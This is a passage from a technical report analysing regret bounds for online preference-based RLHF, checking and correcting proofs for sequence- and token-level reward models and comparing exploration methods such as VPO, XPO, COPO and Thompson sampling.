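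The determinant cannot grow very fast. Each episode adds at most 4 to the sum of the eigenvalues, which starts at λd. For a given sum, the product is largest when all d eigenvalues are equal, so the final determinant is at most (λ + 4K/d)ᵈ, against λᵈ at the start. Since a score u between 0 and 1 is at most 2 log(1 + u), it follows that

sum of the enhancer's scores ≤ 2d log(1 + 4K/(λd)).

In the two-feature example with λ = 1, the eight accuracy comparisons had scores of 1, 1/2, 1/3, ..., 1/8 when the algorithm made them. These add up to 2.72. The determinant rose from 1 to 9, so the lemma limits the sum to 2 log 9, or about 4.39. When the algorithm repeatedly compares along one direction, the sum grows only like log K, and there are d directions, which explains the order d log K (own example).

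The lemma also works for the practical version's batches of 32 comparisons, even though later scores in a batch are out of date. A batch adds at most 32 × 4 = 128 to the matrix in any direction, so an outdated score is at most 1 + 128/λ times the up-to-date one. For ten features and 10,000 comparisons, λ = 122 if the constant is 1, and the regret bound rises by about 43%. With thousands of features, λ is so large that the effect is negligible (own derivation).

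### Putting the pieces together

The parameter error is of order κ√d in each episode, so the square root of its summed squares over K episodes is of order κ√(dK). The uncertainty contributes a factor of √d. Multiplying the two gives κd√K, up to logarithmic factors from the slack, λ and the elliptical potential lemma.

The result can fail in three ways. The true reward may lie outside a confidence set, a model in the set may have an error above the bound from the likelihood argument, or the sampled matrix may differ too much from its average. Each has probability at most δ, so the result holds with probability at least 1 − 3δ.

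Jia's Corollary 1 uses the bound to show that about κ²d²/ε² comparisons, ignoring logarithms, ensure that at least one episode produces a policy within ε of the best. For B = 1, ten features and 10,000 episodes, the leading term κd√K is about 9,500, or 0.95 per episode. The gap can't exceed 2, so even this optimistic figure only limits the average gap to just under half the maximum. Reducing the leading term to 0.1 per episode takes about 900,000 comparisons.

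The omitted factors make the guarantee far weaker. If c₁ = c₂ = 1 and δ = 0.05, the full bound is about 22 per episode after 10,000 episodes, and it falls below the trivial limit of 2 only after about 8 million. Guaranteeing an average gap of 0.1 would take about 10 billion labels (own calculation). The algorithm may do much better, because the proof repeatedly assumes the worst case. The theorem shows how the number of labels needed grows with d, κ and ε, but a developer could not use it to set an annotation budget.

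### The lower bound

Jia's Theorem 2 shows that no algorithm can improve on the factor d√K for every linear reward. For any algorithm and any K of at least d²/(4B²), some reward function gives an expected regret of at least order d√K.

The proof uses a problem with d unknown signs, each of which has only a small effect on the reward. Each response has d features, each equal to 1/√d or −1/√d, and every combination of signs is available. Each true weight is either Δ or −Δ, with Δ = √(d/K)/2. The best response matches the sign of every weight, and each wrong sign lowers the reward by 2Δ/√d = 1/√K.

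With d = 10 and K = 10,000, a wrong sign lowers the reward by 0.01. Flipping the sign of one weight changes the reward difference between two responses by at most 0.02, so it changes the preference probability by at most half a percentage point. The standard error of a proportion estimated from 10,000 labels is also half a percentage point, so the learner could easily get the sign wrong even if all the labels tested it.

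The proof compares the distributions of labels under two reward functions that differ in the sign of one weight. The KL divergence between these distributions over all K comparisons is at most 2KΔ²/d = 1/2. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any event then differs by at most 1/2 between the two cases. Averaged over the possible weights, the learner therefore gets each sign wrong with probability at least 1/4 in every episode. The expected gap in each episode is at least d/(4√K), so the regret over K episodes is at least d√K/4.

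In the example, this gives a gap of 0.025 per episode and a regret of 250. Guessing every sign at random gives a gap of 0.05 per episode. The limit on the KL divergence holds for any pair of responses, so a better exploration rule cannot avoid it.

The same construction also gives a lower bound for fewer than d²/(4B²) comparisons. Setting Δ = B/√d, the largest value that the limit on the weights allows, gives an expected average gap of at least B(1 − B√K/d) (own derivation). Jia's experiments use 9,600 comparisons (300 episodes of 32), and LLaMA2-7B, one of his two models, supplies 4,096 features. With B = 1, no algorithm can guarantee an average gap below about 0.98 in this setting for the worst possible features and rewards, while random guessing gives 1. Training can still work well if a few directions account for most of what annotators prefer, but the theorem does not assume that.

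The lower bound also reveals a mistake in how Theorem 1 treats B. The last steps of its proof add the contributions of κ and B, but the theorem multiplies them. If B is at least 1, the product is valid but looser than necessary. For B = 3, κ is about 405, so the product is about 1,216 and the sum only 408. If B is very small, the product is too small, because κ never falls below 4 and so the sum stays above 4. At K = d²/(4B²), the lower bound is d²/(8B), which grows without limit as B shrinks, while Theorem 1 gives about 2d² times logarithmic factors, so the two bounds cannot both hold for every B. Replacing Bκ with κ + B removes the conflict (own argument). The earlier calculations, which use B = 1, do not depend on this change.

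### Is the factor κ necessary?

Jia calls his upper bound nearly optimal, but the lower bound provides no evidence about κ. In its hard example with ten features and 10,000 comparisons, no two rewards differ by more than 0.1. The logistic curve is almost straight over that range, so the conversion factor is at most 4.01. The example would be the same whether B were 1 or 10, although κ would be about 9.5 for B = 1 and 485 million for B = 10.

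Research on logistic bandits suggests that a factor of κ may be too pessimistic. In a logistic bandit, the learner picks one option per round and sees a yes or no, where yes has probability σ(reward). According to *Instance-Wise Minimax-Optimal Algorithms for Logistic Bandits* (Abeille, Faury and Calauzènes, 2020), the first regret bounds, from 2010, were of order κd√T for T rounds. Later work moved κ into a separate term that does not grow with √T. The paper gives an algorithm whose regret bound has a leading term of d√(T/κ⋆), where κ⋆ is 1/σ′ at the best option's reward, and proves a matching lower bound.

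A larger κ⋆ appears to make the problem easier because regret is measured in the probability of a yes, not in reward. On a flat part of the curve, even a clearly worse option has nearly the same probability of a yes. Near the best option, a gap in reward is about κ⋆ times the gap in probability, so the regret rate corresponds to roughly d√(κ⋆T) in reward (this report's own conversion), which still grows with κ⋆, but only as its square root.

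Their lower bound does not carry over directly to comparisons. A related lower bound in *Learning What to Recommend* (2026) shows why. Its construction also hides d signs, but gives the options a large shared reward m, so that every answer comes from a flat part of the curve. In a comparison, the shared reward cancels, so the learner can compare two good responses with similar rewards and get a label from the steep middle of the curve, however high both rewards are. PbPO does not select for such pairs, and later algorithms avoid the exponential dependence on the reward range.

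The lower bound uses a hard reward function whose reward differences shrink as the number of comparisons K grows. The theorem therefore does not show that regret keeps growing as √K for one fixed reward function, and it does not conflict with results such as the logarithmic regret bound that *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves for an objective with a KL penalty.

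## The regret bound for token-level reward models

When the reward model scores every token separately, the regret bound depends on the length of the responses. Jia's Theorem 3 makes the same assumptions as Theorem 1, except that the true reward is now a sum of token scores, with its own weight vector of length at most B for each of the H positions. The slack ζₖ in the confidence set is of order dH log(Bk√H/δ). With probability at least 1 − 3δ,

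Regret(K) ≤ c₁ γ B κ d H^(3/2) √K log(B√H K/δ), where γ = √(log(1 + 4K / (c₂ H d² log(K/δ)))).

Ignoring logarithms and B, the bound is κdH^(3/2)√K. For the same κ, this is H^(3/2) times the sequence-level bound, or about 2,800 times for responses of 200 tokens. By Corollary 2, about κ²d²H³/ε² comparisons, again ignoring logarithms, are enough to ensure that at least one episode produces a policy within ε of the best. If κ stayed the same, doubling the response length would multiply this number by eight.

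Theorem 4 gives a lower bound of order dH√K, which leaves a factor of κ√H between the two bounds. The √H comes from a loose last step in the proof and can be removed, but κ grows exponentially with H, so Jia is wrong to describe the gap as small.

### One weight vector for each position

The proof concatenates the H weight vectors into one vector with dH entries, and does the same with the features of the H tokens. The response's reward is then the inner product of these two vectors, as in a sequence-level model with dH features. Every step of the earlier proof holds with dH in place of d.

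Squared lengths add up when vectors are joined, so the long feature vector has length at most √H and the long weight vector at most B√H.

Having more weights makes the confidence set shrink more slowly. Consider a model that gives every response zero reward. No other model's log-likelihood can exceed its own by more than log 2 per label. With d = 10, H = 10, B = 1, δ = 0.05 and the unspecified constant in the slack set to 1, the zero-reward model is therefore certain to stay in the set for about the first 1,670 comparisons, compared with about 110 for a sequence-level model with ten features. PbPO need not change the policy while the zero-reward model is in the set (both own calculations).

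Using separate weights for each position is a strong assumption for text. Adding "Well" to the beginning of a response moves every later token one position to the right, where a different weight vector scores it. The learner also can't use what it learns about a feature's importance at position 57 to estimate its importance at position 58.

### Where each power of H comes from

Apart from constants and logarithms, the last line of Jia's proof bounds the regret by

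(κ√(dHK) + BH√(dK)) × √(dH).

The factor on the right is the square root of the enhancer's total score, and the elliptical potential lemma limits that score to about dH. The first term in the brackets, the estimation error, is κ times the square root of the total error in the preference probabilities. This total error is of order dH in each episode because dH weights must be estimated from the labels.

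The second term in the brackets comes from the λI in the covariance matrix, which contributes λ times the squared distance between two weight vectors. That squared distance is at most 4B²H. Jia sets λ to order dH log(K/δ), so the square root of the contribution is of order BH√d in each episode, up to a logarithmic factor.

| Source of the factor | Estimation term | Regularization term |
|---|---|---|
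| Number of weights to determine | √H | none |
| Length of the long weight vector | none | √H |
| Size of λ | none | √H |
| Enhancer's total score | √H | √H |
| Product | H | H^(3/2) |

Multiplying out gives κdH√K for the estimation term and BdH^(3/2)√K for the regularization term. Jia replaces their sum with the product BκdH^(3/2)√K, as he does in the proof of Theorem 1. This product takes κ from the estimation term and the larger power of H from the regularization term.

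Keeping the sum gives a better bound. The limits on features and weights allow two rewards to differ by up to 2BH, so the κ calculated from them is at least e^(2BH), which exceeds BH and therefore B√H. This makes the regularization term the smaller of the two, so regret is of order κdH√K rather than κdH^(3/2)√K (own argument, ignoring constants and logarithms).

### Does the covariance lemma need a larger λ?

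The proof needs λ to be large so that the matrix built from sampled responses stays close to its average. For this step, Jia cites a lemma from a 2021 paper by Zanette, Cheng and Agarwal. As he states it, the lemma allows vectors of any length up to a limit A, but the required λ depends only on their dimension and the number of episodes.

That can't be right for every A. Multiplying all features by 100 multiplies the data part of both matrices by 10,000 and leaves λI unchanged, which has the same effect on the comparison between them as dividing λ by 10,000. The required λ must therefore grow in proportion to A².

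For sequence-level models, a feature difference has length at most 2, so the correction is a constant factor of 4. For token-level models, a feature difference can be as long as 2√H. Dividing all vectors by 2√H brings them to length at most 1, where a λ of order dH log(K/δ) is enough. Undoing the division multiplies λ by 4H, so the original features need a λ of order dH² log(K/δ), which is H times what Jia sets. The regularization term then grows by √H, to BdH²√K (own derivation).

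Theorem 1 provides a check on the BdH²√K term. Dividing the long feature vector by √H and multiplying the long weight vector by √H leaves every reward unchanged and gives a sequence-level model with dH features and a weight limit of BH. Substituting these values into the corrected form of Theorem 1, (κ + B)d√K, gives (κ + BH)dH√K, whose second term is again BdH²√K.

A sharper inequality, the matrix Chernoff inequality for sequentially collected data, would justify Jia's smaller λ. It controls all directions at once and depends only logarithmically on the dimension, so a λ of order H log(dHK/δ) is enough, and Jia's choice normally exceeds that. His H^(3/2) is therefore probably correct for the regularization term, even though the lemma he cites does not establish it (own argument).

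The final order does not depend on the version. Because κ is larger than BH, even a regularization term of BdH²√K stays below κdH√K.

### κ grows exponentially with length

If each token's reward lies between −1 and 1, the total reward of a ten-token response lies between −10 and 10, and two responses can differ by up to 20. The formula for κ then gives about 4.9 × 10⁸, compared with 9.5 for a sequence-level model whose rewards lie between −1 and 1. For 200 tokens, κ is about 5 × 10¹⁷³ (own calculation).

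This growth in κ outweighs the explicit powers of H. Going from ten tokens to eleven multiplies κ by about 7.4. The number of comparisons in Corollary 2 contains the factor κ²H³, so that extra token multiplies it by about 73, of which only a factor of 1.33 comes from H³.

With B = 1, ten features, ten tokens and 10,000 episodes, the leading term of the regret bound in Theorem 3 is about 1.5 billion per episode, ignoring constants and logarithms. No gap can exceed 20, and the term falls below 20 only after about 6 × 10¹⁹ comparisons. These figures are my own calculations.

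Such large reward differences are unrealistic. With a difference of 20, an annotator who follows the Bradley-Terry model would choose the worse response about once in 500 million comparisons. Real annotators make mistakes far more often, so a developer who fits a reward model to their labels will rarely find evidence for differences of this size. But the theorem has to cover every reward model in the class, and Assumption 3 allows token scores that all push the difference in the same direction.

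### Limiting the total reward

The two reward models can be compared fairly only if their total rewards have the same range. Setting B = 1/H limits each token's reward to 1/H and the total to 1, so κ is 9.5 for any length H.

The estimation term is then 9.5 × dH√K. The regularization term is d√(HK) with Jia's λ and dH√K with the larger λ, so the bound is of order κdH√K in both cases. The bound still grows with response length, but proportionally instead of exponentially.

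Putting B = 1/H directly into Theorem 3 gives κd√(HK), which is too small because Jia's product is at least as large as the estimation term only if B√H ≥ 1, and here B√H = 1/√H. For long enough responses, the result would fall below the lower bound in Theorem 4 (own argument).

That lower bound also shows that the factor H is unavoidable for this class. The proof repeats the hidden-sign construction of Theorem 2 with dH signs instead of d, so the expected gap is at least dH/(4√K) in every episode. With ten features, ten tokens and 10,000 episodes, this is 0.25, compared with 0.025 for the sequence-level model. Limiting the total reward to 1 does not remove the factor, because the example needs weight vectors of length only 0.05, and B is 0.1.

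The token-level example assumes that, at each position, every possible pattern of d signs has a matching token, which requires at least 2^d different tokens. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens is enough for 14 signs but not for the 4,096 features of LLaMA2-7B. The sequence-level example avoids this problem because there are more than 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ possible responses of 274 tokens. A modified token-level example, in which each prompt tests only 14 of the features, gives a lower bound of order H√(14dK). With a realistic vocabulary, the lower bound from this construction therefore still grows in proportion to H but depends less strongly on d (own derivation).

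### Sharing weights across positions

The factor H disappears if one weight vector θ scores the tokens at all positions. The response's reward is then

r = θ · (φ(s₁, a₁) + φ(s₂, a₂) + … + φ(s_H, a_H)).

This is a sequence-level model whose features are the sum of the token features. With B = 1/H, it is equivalent to averaging the token features and using a weight vector of length at most 1. Theorem 1 then applies directly, and the bound returns to κd√K.

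The table compares the models for ten features and ten tokens. The last column gives the leading term in the number of labels needed to reduce the average gap to 5% of the full reward range (calculated for this report from the estimation term).

| Reward model | Weights | Largest total reward | κ | Leading term in labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence-level | 10 | 1 | 9.5 | 907,000 |
| Token-level, separate weights, each token up to 1 | 100 | 10 | 4.9 × 10⁸ | 2.4 × 10²¹ |
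| Token-level, separate weights, total up to 1 | 100 | 1 | 9.5 | 91 million |
| Token-level, shared weights, total up to 1 | 10 | 1 | 9.5 | 907,000 |

The first and last rows have the same value, although only one of the two models scores individual tokens. The two middle rows have larger values because they allow more reward models. Jia's token-level bound is therefore larger because it covers a larger class of reward models, and it is not evidence that scoring tokens is worse than scoring whole responses.

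The larger class can be worth using despite its larger regret bound. It contains every shared-weight model with the same limit B as a special case, and it can also represent rewards that depend on position. Suppose annotators care a lot about whether a response opens by refusing the request, but hardly notice similar words near the end. If the features do not record position, no shared weight vector can reproduce these preferences, so realizability fails and Theorem 1's smaller bound does not apply.

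A developer can also make an intermediate choice by dividing the response into g parts and sharing weights within each part. The model then has dg weights, and the bound is κdg√K for total rewards up to 1. For a 200-token response divided into ten parts, the factor g would be 10 instead of 200 (own derivation).

The reward model in Jia's experiments, a linear layer on a frozen language model, seems closer to the shared version. If the same layer scores every token, the number of weights does not depend on length, so the factor H in Theorem 3 does not describe the model he trained. That model performed slightly better than the sequence-level one.

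### When the features describe the whole trajectory

An earlier result avoids the factor H in the number of weights in a similar way. In *Dueling RL*, Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021) studied a learner that runs two policies in each episode and sees only which of the two trajectories an annotator prefers. They assume that a known function turns each trajectory into d numbers, and that the score is linear in them. The function may add up features of single steps, but it could also record whether a response contradicts itself, for example, which no sum of separate step features can express in general.

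If the learner knows how its actions affect the environment, as it does in text generation, the regret bound is of order SHd√K, ignoring logarithms. S appears to be the limit on the length of the weight vector, since it has that meaning in the definition of κ. The bound is linear in H even though the model has only d weights. It also covers more than Jia's bound, because it applies to the classical dueling regret, which an enhancer's bad responses would increase.

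κ does not appear in the stated bound, although the radius of the confidence set is proportional to it. Pacchiano and colleagues note that the limit on the feature vector's norm may depend on H. If the features are a sum over H steps, each with norm up to 1, the sum can have norm H. With a weight vector of norm 1, κ is then again of order e^H or more (own calculation). The explicit factor H therefore understates the bound's dependence on H unless something else limits the total score.

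For an unknown environment, their bound is of order

(√d + H² + number of states)√(dK) + √(number of states × number of actions × HK).

The regret bound would be useless for text if the learner treated generation as an unknown environment, because every possible prefix is a separate state. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about a billion two-token prefixes for each prompt. The problem disappears if the learner knows that each new token is added to the end of the text.

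They also compare regret measured in scores with regret measured in preference probabilities. When the features and weights have length at most 1, regret in preference probabilities is between about 1/7.4 and 1/2 of regret in scores, so a √K bound on one gives a √K bound on the other. The comparison relies on the same limit on total reward. If scores can differ by 20, two policies may both lose to the best one almost every time, even though one is far worse than the other.

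### Asking for labels on parts of a response

Another way to reduce κ is to collect labels on parts of responses instead of whole responses. Suppose a developer divides both responses into m equal parts and asks for a label on each pair of parts, and the probability of each label depends only on the difference between those two parts' rewards. Each part has H/m tokens, so that difference is at most 2BH/m.

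Each part has its own confidence set for dH/m weights, and the enhancer maximizes the sum of the parts' scores. Repeating the proof gives a regret of order κₘdH√K, where κₘ is the value of κ for a single part. Only κ changes with the size of the parts, because the learner still has dH weights to estimate and the factor dH stays the same. The table gives the value of κ for ten tokens (own derivation).

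| Labels per episode (m) | κ if each token's reward can reach 1 | κ if the total reward can reach 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 × 10⁸ | 9.5 |
| 2 | 22,028 | 5.1 |
| 5 | 57 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 9.5 | 4.0 |

Labels on parts help greatly in the first case and hardly at all in the second. If the total reward is limited to 1, going from one label per episode to ten reduces the number of episodes by a factor of about 5.6, since the number of episodes depends on κ². But each episode then uses ten labels, so the total number of labels rises by about 80%.

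These are upper bounds, and they assume that annotators judge a part on the same scale as a whole response. A person who reads one wrong line of a proof may reject that line with near certainty, even if it would hardly affect their verdict on the whole proof. Each label would then carry more information than the calculation assumes. Labels on very short parts carry less, because an annotator has little basis for judging a single word such as "the". The case for finer labels depends on which effect is stronger, and that cannot be determined from the regret bound.

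### Dividing one reward among the tokens

Developers usually have only one label per pair of responses, but may still want token scores to train the policy. *DPO Meets PPO* (Zhong, Shan and colleagues, 2024) proposes Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO) for this case. RTO starts from a fixed set of comparisons between whole responses and assumes, as Jia does, that the Bradley-Terry formula applies to the sum of the token rewards.

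Token-level reward models are meant to address a problem in proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard reinforcement learning method for language models. Common implementations give the reward model's whole score to the last token and zero to the others, apart from a KL penalty at each token. PPO then has to infer which of several hundred earlier token choices contributed to the score.

RTO takes its token scores from a model trained with DPO. Because token probabilities multiply, DPO's expression for the reward splits into a sum over tokens:

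β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) = sum over h of β log(π(aₕ|sₕ) / π₀(aₕ|sₕ)).

Each term on the right can serve as the score of one token, and PPO then trains the policy on these scores. In the 2025 revision of their paper, Zhong and colleagues report that RTO beat PPO by 7.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.1 points on Arena-Hard, and matched PPO's performance with an eighth of the data. They also prove that a version of RTO with maximum-likelihood reward learning can find a near-optimal policy efficiently. This guarantee is for learning from a fixed dataset, so it has no regret over episodes to compare with Jia's.

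The experimental gain is consistent with the larger regret bound. RTO's token scores come from one neural network that shares its parameters across all positions, so the number of parameters does not grow with response length. The gain also concerns the difficulty of finding a good policy, which Jia's theory leaves out. The theory assumes that the algorithm finds the exact best policy for each reward model, so it makes no difference how a response's reward is divided among its tokens. PPO has to find a good policy from noisy samples, and the division can then matter a great deal.

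*KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (Brown, Wells and colleagues, 2025) points out that a developer can treat a response as one choice or as a series of token choices and still have the same objective. This holds when later rewards are not discounted, because the KL penalty on the whole response then equals the expected sum of the penalties on its tokens. The paper's algorithm works token by token but uses a reward model that scores only the finished response. A token-by-token policy therefore does not require a token-level reward model, and treating generation as a series of choices does not by itself add weights to estimate.

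In *S2T-RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical of token scores. They argue that deriving them from a single response-level score is ill-posed, because many sets of token scores add up to the same total. Dividing the score very finely can also amplify noise in the preference labels and make training unstable. They propose dividing the reward among sentences first, because people tend to judge claims, instructions and tone, which usually take at least a sentence to express.

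To find out how much a sentence matters, Chen and colleagues replace it with several variants and record how the reward model's score and the sentence's numerical representation change. A regression on these changes estimates which shifts in meaning affect the score. A bargaining formula from game theory then sets each sentence's share of the total reward, and a small network divides that share among the sentence's tokens. The shares always add up to the original score, and the reward model needs no retraining. They report more stable training in several settings, and competitive alignment with preferences.

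Their objection applies to training but does not affect the regret proof. The proof uses only the expected difference in total reward between the best policy and the reference policy, so the learner does not have to identify individual token scores. Two reward models that always agree on totals give the same difference. The ambiguity becomes harmful when a training algorithm uses the individual scores as if the labels had determined them.

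### Choosing tokens one at a time

The regret bounds above also assume that the learner can search over complete policies. Shin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Tokenized Bandit for LLM Decoding and Alignment*, study a learner that must build each response token by token and cannot take a token back. After each finished response, the learner sees a noisy numerical score instead of a comparison. In their linear version, a single vector of d weights, with norm at most 1, scores the features of the whole response.

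Even so, some problems of this kind are impossible to learn. For responses of up to H tokens, the worst-case regret after K rounds is at least of order K(1 − 1/2^(H−2)). With ten tokens, the factor in brackets is 0.996. These problems are hard because the features of a partial response may give no information about how it will end, so a wrong first token can rule out every good ending.

Without the linear assumption, and with the same prompt in every round, regret over K rounds is at least of order min(√(n^H K), K) for a vocabulary of n tokens and responses of length H. With only two tokens and responses of length 20, this lower bound grows linearly in K for the first million rounds.

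These results are compatible with Jia's √K bound, most likely because PbPO's theory assumes that each update solves the search problem exactly. Generating text one token at a time does not guarantee an exact solution (own argument).

Shin and colleagues make learning possible by also assuming that the difference between the scores of two partial responses of equal length does not increase when both receive the same next token. They also need the loss from a wrong token to be small when the learner first departs from the best response, and they need the features of partial responses, as measured by the covariance matrix, to be at most c times as large as those of complete ones. Their algorithm repeatedly picks the token with the highest optimistic score and has a regret of order cH√(dK log K), which is linear in H.

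An additive reward satisfies the main assumption exactly when a token's score does not depend on the text before it. The same token then adds the same amount to both responses, so the difference between their rewards does not change. Language often violates this assumption. "This drug is very" and "This drug is not" may seem about equally good as beginnings, but adding "safe" to both produces opposite claims, only one of which is true (own example).

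Shin and colleagues tested the assumption with representations from an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on two datasets, TruthfulQA and HH-RLHF. On average, the distance between two texts fell as they shared more tokens at the end. But the theorem requires that the difference in scores never grow, for any pair of texts and any token, and the average can fall even if a minority of important pairs move apart.

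## Optimistic exploration and the cost of large reward differences

PbPO trains one policy to explore and another to give good answers. The main alternative trains a single policy on an objective with an extra term that favours uncertain responses. Xie and colleagues give the usual argument for such optimism. If a policy acts on the most favourable estimate that the data allow, either the estimate is right and the policy earns a high reward, or it is wrong and the new labels help to correct it.

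An optimistic learner doesn't have to search for a second policy, and some versions don't need a covariance matrix. But the first guarantees for these methods contain factors that grow exponentially with the range of rewards, as κ does in Jia's theorems.

### Tilting the reward model towards high values

Cen, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, change how the learner fits the reward model. Their algorithm, VPO, maximizes

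L(r) + α × (largest value of J_β(π, r) over all policies π),

where L is the log-likelihood of the labels, J_β is the expected reward minus the KL penalty, and α sets the strength of the bonus. Among reward models that fit the labels about equally well, this favours one under which some policy could do very well. The next policy is the best one for that reward model.

Adding a positive constant to every reward would raise the bonus without changing the model's predictions about comparisons. Cen and colleagues therefore consider only reward models whose average reward is zero under a fixed calibration policy π_c.

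This restriction also leads to a simple training objective. For the best policy π_r under a reward model r, the quantity r − β log(π_r/π₀) is the same for every response to a given prompt. Its average is therefore the same whichever policy writes the responses. Averaged over π_r's own responses, it is the value in the bonus. Averaged over π_c's responses, the reward part is zero and only −β log(π_r/π₀) remains. Substituting this into the DPO objective gives the loss

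DPO loss + αβ × (average of log π(y|x) over responses y from π_c).

The extra term reduces the loss when the learned policy assigns lower probability to responses from the calibration policy π_c, so it pushes the learned policy away from π_c. With the opposite sign, the term gives a pessimistic method for offline data.

In each episode, VPO samples both responses from the current policy. For linear rewards with weight vectors of length at most B, Cen and colleagues bound the regret in J_β by the order of

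e^(2B + B/β) √(MdK),

where M is the largest ratio of a response's probability under π_c to its probability under π₀. The policy whose gap enters the regret also writes both responses, so this regret includes the cost of exploration, which Jia's leaves out.

The exponential factor is very large for realistic values of the penalty coefficient β. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, note that the best reported values of β for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF, were around 0.01 and 0.02. With B = 1, the factor is about 163,000 for β = 0.1 and about 4 × 10²² for β = 0.02 (own calculation).

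### A one-line change to online DPO

Xie and colleagues' algorithm, Exploratory Preference Optimization (XPO), samples one response from the current policy and the other from the starting model. Its loss is

DPO loss + α × (sum of log π(ỹ|x) over all past responses ỹ from the starting model).

This is essentially VPO's loss with the starting model as the calibration policy. To lower this loss, the learner has to move probability away from what the starting model usually writes, as long as the labels don't contradict the change.

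The guarantee for XPO is more general than the one for VPO. It doesn't require linear rewards, and it covers token-by-token generation. It assumes that the set of policies Π contains the best policy for J_β, and that |log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x))| is at most W/β for every policy and response. If total rewards lie between 0 and R, then with probability at least 1 − δ the best of the K + 1 policies that XPO produces has a gap of at most the order of

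(W + R) e^(2R) √(C_cov log(|Π|K/δ) / K),

apart from a further logarithmic factor. Xie and colleagues suggest using validation data to identify this best policy.

The coverability coefficient, C_cov, measures how well the best possible dataset could cover the policies in Π, not how well the starting model covers them. For any fixed distribution of responses, there is a largest ratio between a response's probability under some policy in Π and its probability under that distribution. C_cov is the smallest value of this largest ratio over all distributions.

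In the example where passive exploration fails, the learner chooses between only two policies. An equal mixture of the two gives every response at least half the probability that either policy gives it, so C_cov is at most 2. But for β = 0.01, the best policy makes the good response about 268,000 times as probable as the starting model does, so a guarantee based on the starting model's coverage would be very weak (own calculation).

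The extension to tokens requires that the only randomness in text generation come from the prompt and the choice of tokens. A token-level policy can be written in terms of a score f for each token in its context. Xie and colleagues show that, for a whole response, β log(π/π₀) equals the true reward, minus a term that depends only on the prompt, plus a sum of Bellman errors. A Bellman error is the difference between a token's score and the correct one, which is the token's reward plus the value of continuing from the resulting text. For the best policy, all these errors are zero. Fitting DPO therefore makes the sums of these errors small using only labels on whole responses.

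Response length is not a separate factor in the bound, but it still affects the bound through R, C_cov and the number of policies. In the earlier example of ten-token responses, whose total rewards have a range of 20, e^(2R) is about 2 × 10¹⁷ (own calculation).

The objective is also hard to optimize. Xie and colleagues point out that the bonus makes the objective non-convex even for simple policies with linear scores, and they expect optimization to become harder as β shrinks. Their theorem assumes an exact solution, as Jia's theorems do.

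### Counting how often a response has appeared

Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration*, start from an explicit measure of uncertainty. For linear rewards, their policy maximizes

J_β(π, r̂) + ξ √(v · (Σ + λI)⁻¹v),

where r̂ is the best-fitting reward model, v is the average feature vector of π's responses, Σ is the covariance matrix of past feature differences without the λI term, and ξ is the radius of the confidence set. The square root resembles PbPO's score, but here it is added to the estimated reward, and v is not a difference from a reference policy.

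If every prompt-response pair has its own feature, Bai and colleagues replace the square root with the average of 1/√(N(x, y) + λ), where N(x, y) is the number of times the pair has appeared in the data. Their practical algorithm, COPO, adds α times this average to the DPO objective, which gives the largest bonus to responses that have never appeared.

COPO estimates how often a response has appeared with a coin-flipping network, because almost every text response is new and exact counts would be useless. Each time a response appears, the algorithm pairs it with a new random vector whose entries are 1 or −1, and trains a small network to predict the vector from a frozen language model's representation of the response. If the response has appeared m times, the best prediction is the average of its m random vectors, and the mean square of that average's entries is about 1/m. The bonus is the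 square root of this value, so a response seen four times gets about 1/2 and one seen 100 times gets about 1/10. Responses with similar representations share part of their counts.

In their experiments, Bai and colleagues generate one new response per prompt at temperature zero, so the model always picks the most probable token, and they rank this response against two stored ones. The exploration bonus therefore affects the collected data only if training with it changes which tokens are most probable.

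Bai and colleagues state a regret bound of order κd√K, with B in place of 2B in the formula for κ. But their proof has a gap, because it applies the elliptical potential lemma to the average features of single responses, while the matrix is built only from feature differences.

This step fails in an example with one prompt and two responses, whose features are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Every comparison adds information in the direction (1, −1) and none in the direction (1, 1). With λ = 4, as in the theorem, v · (Σ + λI)⁻¹v is at least 1/8 for every policy, however many comparisons the learner collects. Over 10,000 episodes these terms add up to at least 1,250, but the lemma as used in the proof would limit the sum to about 34. Measuring features relative to a reference policy would remove the direction (1, 1), but the learner would then also have to sample comparisons with that policy (own argument).

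Replacing the square root with counts can also change the size of the bonus. If a policy spreads its probability evenly over 100 untried responses and λ = 1, the square root is 0.1, but the average count bonus is 1 (own calculation). COPO's practical bonus is a reasonable way to reward novelty, but the regret theorem does not justify it.

### Drawing a reward model at random

Posterior sampling, also called Thompson sampling, explores without a bonus. In each episode, the learner draws one reward model with probability proportional to how well it explains the labels, then uses the best policy for that model.

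In the earlier example, one reward model gives clarity a weight of 0.7 and the other gives it −0.5. If both were equally plausible at the start, three clarity labels give the first model a probability of about 62%. The learner therefore tries the clear policy in about 62% of episodes and the accurate one in the rest. With 30 labels in the same proportion, the first model's probability rises to over 99% (own calculation). The learner explores because it is uncertain which model is right, so it explores less as labels accumulate.

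*Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation* (Feng and Fu, 2025) proves a regret bound of order √K for a Thompson sampling algorithm. The bound also depends on the response length and the complexity of the class of value functions. Sampling from the exact distribution over reward models is infeasible for a large neural network, so a practical version has to approximate it, for instance with several separately trained models.

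### Does the bonus make the policy optimistic?

Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, argue that VPO's type of bonus has no effect under a KL penalty. Without the calibration constraint, the highest achievable value of J_β for one prompt is

β log(average of e^(r/β) over responses from π₀).

Li and colleagues replace r with DPO's expression β log(π/π₀). The average then becomes the average of π/π₀ over responses from π₀, which equals the sum of π's probabilities, or 1. Its logarithm is zero for every policy, so the bonus doesn't change the policies that training produces.

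The algebra is correct for this formula, but the formula omits Cen and colleagues' calibration constraint. Without it, the learner can add any constant to the rewards, so every policy can reach the same bonus. The constraint fixes the average reward under π_c at zero. The bonus then becomes −β times the average of log(π/π₀) over π_c's responses, which depends on the policy.

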